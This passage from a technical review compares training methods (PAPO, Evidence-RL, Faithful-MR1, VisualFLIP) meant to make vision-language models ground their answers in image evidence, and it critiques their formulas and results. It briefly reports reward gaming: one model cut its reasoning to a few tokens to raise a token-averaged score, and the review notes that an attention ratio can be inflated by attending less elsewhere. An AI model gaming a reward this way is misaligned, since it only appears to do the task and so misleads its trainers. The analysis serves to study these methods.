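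Before the collapse, the model became less certain of its next token whether the image was intact or masked. Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for uncertainty in both cases, which they call the double entropy loss. The penalty kept the 7B model stable at this weight. At a weight of 0.04, training collapsed even with the penalty, and a 3B model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for plain GRPO. Larger models and completely black images made collapse more likely.

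With the safeguard, PAPO raised the 7B model's average accuracy from 58.8% to 61.7%. About three-fifths of that gain came from one counting benchmark, where the score rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The largest relative gain in overall average accuracy, 17.5%, was over a DAPO run that collapsed during training. When Wang and colleagues gave DAPO an entropy penalty too, PAPO's lead shrank from 8.2 points to 0.9.

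PAPO seems to reduce misreadings of the image. Of 60 cases where the GRPO model had misread the image, PAPO answered 41% correctly. But Wang and colleagues didn't test whether its answers depended more on the evidence the question required.

### Comparing the evidence with other regions

*Evidence-RL* (2026) describes a more specific test, called counterfactual evidence disentanglement. The program hides a region that probably contains the evidence, then separately hides three other regions of the same size. A response scores well only if hiding the first region hurts it more than hiding the others.

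For each region, they compute the drop in the log-probability of the answer:

s(region) = log P(answer | intact image) − log P(answer | region hidden)

They combine the four drops into an evidence margin,

m = tanh((s(evidence) − mean of the other drops) / (standard deviation of the other drops + ε))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The margin lies between −1 and 1. It enters GRPO through the reward

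R = R_ans · g(m) + 0.1 m, with g(m) = ½ (1 + tanh(m / 0.2))

where R_ans scores the correctness of the answer. The factor g is close to 1 for a clearly positive margin, 0.5 for a margin of 0, and close to 0 for a clearly negative one.

The table shows this calculation for four responses that all correctly answer "green". The first four numeric columns give the probability of that answer as a percentage.

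| What the answer depends on | Intact image | Cart hidden | Other regions hidden, one at a time | Margin m | Factor g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cart | 80 | 20 | 76, 72, 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Any part of the image | 80 | 40 | 50, 40, 32 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| The wording of the question | 80 | 80 | 80, 79, 78 | −0.84 | 0.00 |
| Mostly the wording, slightly the cart | 80 | 76 | 80, 79, 78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

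In the first row, hiding the cart lowers the log-probability by log(80/20) = 1.39. Hiding another region lowers it by 0.13 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The cart's drop is about 18 standard deviations above that average, which gives the maximum margin. In the second row, hiding the cart halves the probability, but so does hiding an average piece of the street. A measure of general dependence on the image would give this response a high grounding score, but the comparison with other regions gives it a margin of 0.

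The last row shows a weakness. Hiding the cart lowers the probability by only four percentage points, but the response gets the same margin as the first response because the other three drops happen to be small and similar. A large ε would prevent this, but the paper doesn't give the value of ε. With only three regions for comparison, the standard deviation is also a very rough estimate.

The formula also weakens the researchers' claim that correctness remains the dominant signal. If R_ans is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer with the maximum margin earns 0.10, more than the −0.08 earned by the correct guess in the third row.

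Some of the printed rewards look noisy too. Three responses to a question about framed pictures all correctly mention one picture with a blue border or frame, in almost the same words, but their rewards are 0.68, 0.33 and 0.23. The researchers attribute such differences to how well each response used the visual evidence, but it is hard to see what the first response did better.

### Why the region becomes an average

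The program hides a region after the vision encoder has processed the image, by replacing each of the region's visual tokens with the average of the neighbouring tokens outside the region. The researchers treat a token as the sum of a background component, which fits its surroundings, and an evidence component. An ideal intervention would remove only the evidence component. Setting the token to zero removes both, and random noise adds something new. The average of the neighbours keeps most of the background, so a drop in probability is more likely to come from the missing evidence.

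In a test of how well each replacement discriminated, averages scored 0.67, zeros 0.64 and noise 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. This order supports the argument, but the differences are small. The tokens are also replaced only after the encoder has mixed information between patches, so the tokens around the cart, and therefore their average, may still carry some of its colour.

### Controls with other regions

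The evidence regions come from COCO, a dataset of photographs with boxes around common objects. Nobody drew these boxes for the particular question, so the researchers had to check that the boxes marked the evidence well enough.

On counting questions, hiding the evidence region hurt the response more than hiding other regions did in 63.4% of cases. This fell to 40.4% when a blank image replaced the photograph, so the signal comes from the picture. On yes/no questions about whether an object was present, the share was only 55.0% even with the original photograph. Using a box around a random object as the evidence region cut the average margin over seven types of question from 0.268 to 0.015. Shifted boxes and boxes around the wrong kind of object also gave much weaker signals than the original boxes.

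These controls show that the score usually responds to the right object, but in more than a third of the counting questions the supposed evidence mattered no more than other regions. The score also doesn't need a precise location. In a small test with 41 questions, moving the box by 20% of the image's shorter side raised the average margin from 0.386 to 0.532.

All of this concerns the score itself. The researchers don't report training a model with random evidence regions, which Shrestha and colleagues did with HINT and SCR.

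### What Evidence-RL improved

After training on about 15,000 questions, average scores over nine benchmarks rose by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 5.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 11.3 for Qwen3.5-9B. Only Qwen3.5-9B has a comparison with training on correct answers alone.

| Qwen3.5-9B | VLMsAreBlind | MMMU | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 |
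| Correct answers only | 72.9 | 36.0 | 61.2 |
| PAPO | 70.0 | 33.2 | 41.1 |
| Evidence-RL | 73.1 | 75.7 | 73.8 |

The 12.6-point lead over training on correct answers alone probably overstates the benefit, because that training lowered the model's score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, by 30 points. The PAPO run had evidently failed as well, since 58% of its responses hit the length limit, often in repetitive loops.

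The gain over the untrained model is doubtful for another reason. The untrained model's score on VLMsAreBlind, a test of simple shapes and lines, is 46.44%, exactly the score listed for the much older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One of the two may be a copying mistake. Evidence-RL beat the answer-only version by only 0.2 points on this test. However, three training runs with different seeds gave very similar results, so chance is unlikely to explain the scores.

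Training with the score led to degenerate behaviour when the researchers applied it to the whole reasoning instead of the final answer. The score was an average over tokens, so the model could raise it by leaving out words that didn't depend on the image. On counting questions, the reasoning averaged 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the standard version. One complete response was "The beds/2". The researchers therefore score only the final answer.

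The reward can also discourage a model from using general knowledge when it would be useful. Some ScienceQA questions come with a blank image, such as one that asks for the mass of a cement truck. Before training, the model chose the right option, but after training it answered that the mass couldn't be determined from the image. The researchers consider this the intended behaviour, but it may not suit a user who wants the answer.

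### Faithful-MR1, first stage

Evidence-RL scores an answer as a whole. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) first uses supervised training to teach the model to locate the evidence. It then finds the individual words that depend on the evidence and rewards attention to the image at those words.

In this stage, the prompt includes an instruction to gather the relevant visual cues into a special focus token, which comes before the reasoning. If s is the share of this token's attention that falls on labelled evidence boxes, the extra loss is

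−0.8 log s − 0.2 log(1 − s)

The loss is lowest at s = 0.8, so training moves 80% of the token's attention onto the evidence and leaves the rest for the area around it. The researchers apply this loss in the last four layers, alongside the usual loss for imitating 6,000 example responses. Later words can draw on the focus token, but they can also draw on the photograph directly or use neither. Unlike the attention training in EASE, this loss doesn't affect the response's attention.

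### Faithful-MR1, second stage

The second stage uses reinforcement learning on another 13,200 questions. After the model writes a response, a program masks the labelled regions and runs the same response through the model again. At each position t, it compares the two sets of next-token probabilities:

Dₜ = KL(probabilities with the intact image ‖ probabilities with the evidence masked)

In "the cart is green", hiding the cart may change the prediction for "green" a great deal and the prediction for "is" hardly at all. Words with a high Dₜ count as vision-dependent. The program then computes

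ratio = average attention to the image at vision-dependent words / average attention to the image at other words

A response earns an attention reward of 1 if the ratio exceeds 2 and the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. GRPO computes separate advantages for the answer and attention rewards, then adds them, with a weight of 0.3 on attention for the 7B model. If four of eight responses are correct and two of those also earn the attention reward, those two have a total advantage of 1.52, compared with 0.83 for the other two correct responses and −1.17 for the wrong ones.

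The mask selects which words the attention reward scores, but the reward counts attention to any part of the image, so attention to the awning at the word "green" is rewarded as much as attention to the cart. A response can also pass by attending less to the image at its other words. If "green" places 6% of its attention on the image and the other words average 4%, the ratio is 1.5. Lowering that average to 2.5% raises the ratio to 2.4 without any more attention from "green".

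### What each stage contributed

The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in per cent, on five mathematical benchmarks, on two general ones and on all seven.

| Training | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 49.7 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 45.8 | 53.0 | 47.9 |
| Supervised stage without the focus token, then GRPO | 46.7 | 53.4 | 48.6 |
| Supervised stage with the focus token, then GRPO | 47.3 | 53.9 | 49.2 |
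| The same plus the attention reward (Faithful-MR1) | 49.9 | 54.8 | 51.3 |

The focus token and its loss added 0.6 points, and the attention reward added 2.1. Both needed moderate weights. When either attention term had a high weight, the 3B model's accuracy held up less well across ten versions of the same problem than when that term was left out.

The paper doesn't report training runs with random regions or randomly chosen words, so the ablation doesn't show whether the masked regions had to be correct or whether choosing the words by masking mattered.

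The researchers tried to measure how the model used information from the image. For 788 mathematical problems, Gemini-3-Flash listed the facts that a solver must read from the figure, then judged whether each response stated those facts correctly and whether its derivation used them. In the table, the "stated and used" column is the product of the two columns before it, and all values are percentages. Vision-SR1 learned to describe the image before reasoning, and VPPO concentrates training on tokens that depend on the image.

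| Model | Facts stated correctly | Share of those used | Stated and used | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 65.2 | 63.3 | 41.3 | 26.5 |
| Vision-SR1 | 74.6 | 49.4 | 36.9 | 41.8 |
| VPPO | 65.1 | 62.9 | 40.9 | 41.9 |
| Faithful-MR1 | 61.3 | 66.7 | 40.9 | 45.1 |

*Faithful-MR1* emphasises the third column, where its model leads, and argues that using visual facts matters more for accuracy than stating them. But its model also stated fewer facts, so the share of necessary facts it both stated and used was about the same as before training, while accuracy rose by almost 19 points. Something else must account for most of that rise, perhaps better geometry or better use of facts the model never wrote down. The measure also depends on one judge's reading of the text and doesn't test whether changing a fact would change the answer.

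### What hiding a region can miss

A photograph with a black rectangle in it is unlike most training images, so the model may become less certain of everything. The drop would then have little to do with the missing cart. *Evidence-RL* addresses this directly by comparing three kinds of replacement. Wang and colleagues compared the results of training with masks of different sizes and kinds, but did not measure how much of the drop came from the mask being unfamiliar. *Faithful-MR1* reports no such comparison.

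A model can also learn to react to the mask itself. Hiding other regions of the same size is a good control for this, but only Evidence-RL does so among the three methods. *DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar control in a different kind of training. It rewards a model for answering "unknown" when the evidence is masked. A model trained only on those examples could learn to say "unknown" whenever it sees a mask, so *DeFacto* also masks irrelevant regions and rewards the normal answer there.

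Redundant evidence is harder to deal with. Suppose a sign beside the cart reads "The Little Green Cart". Even if the model took the colour from the cart, it can read the sign when the cart is hidden, so "green" stays likely and the score suggests that the cart didn't matter. If a comparison region covers the sign, "green" also stays likely because the cart is still visible. Masking both together would reveal the dependence. Faithful-MR1 masks all the labelled regions at once, which helps if the labels include both clues. None of the three papers tests how often redundancy hides dependence. Redundancy could do real harm in Xu and colleagues' method, which penalises a model more for correctly inferring "green" from the sign than for guessing wrongly.

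Wrong labels affect every method that hides a chosen region. If the box is on the awning, a response that reads the cart's colour from the cart earns a low margin under Evidence-RL. *Evidence-RL* reports how wrong boxes change the score, but not how they affect a model trained on them. Gemini-3-Flash drew the boxes for Faithful-MR1 from the image, the question and the correct answer, and the paper gives no error rate. PAPO avoids the problem because it uses no labels.

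### Changing the evidence instead of hiding it

Replacing a green cart with a red one avoids some of these difficulties. The picture still looks normal, and a model that uses the cart should now answer "red". *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind DLR) applies this principle to 687 pairs of images. Both images in a pair come with the same question, but a small edit to one changes the correct answer. Three-quarters of the pairs are computer-generated, and the rest come from mathematical problems with figures.

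When Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly for at least one image in a pair, it gave the same answer for both images 53.0% of the time. DeepEyes, which started from that model, had the same rate. GPT-5.5's rate was 5.8%. A low rate doesn't mean a model is accurate, because it can change its answer and still be wrong. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest rate, 2.9%, but answered correctly for both images in only 41.6% of all pairs.

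This test would show whether models trained with masks have learned to use the evidence or only to react when it disappears. None of the 24 models that Zhu and colleagues tested was trained with PAPO, Evidence-RL or Faithful-MR1.
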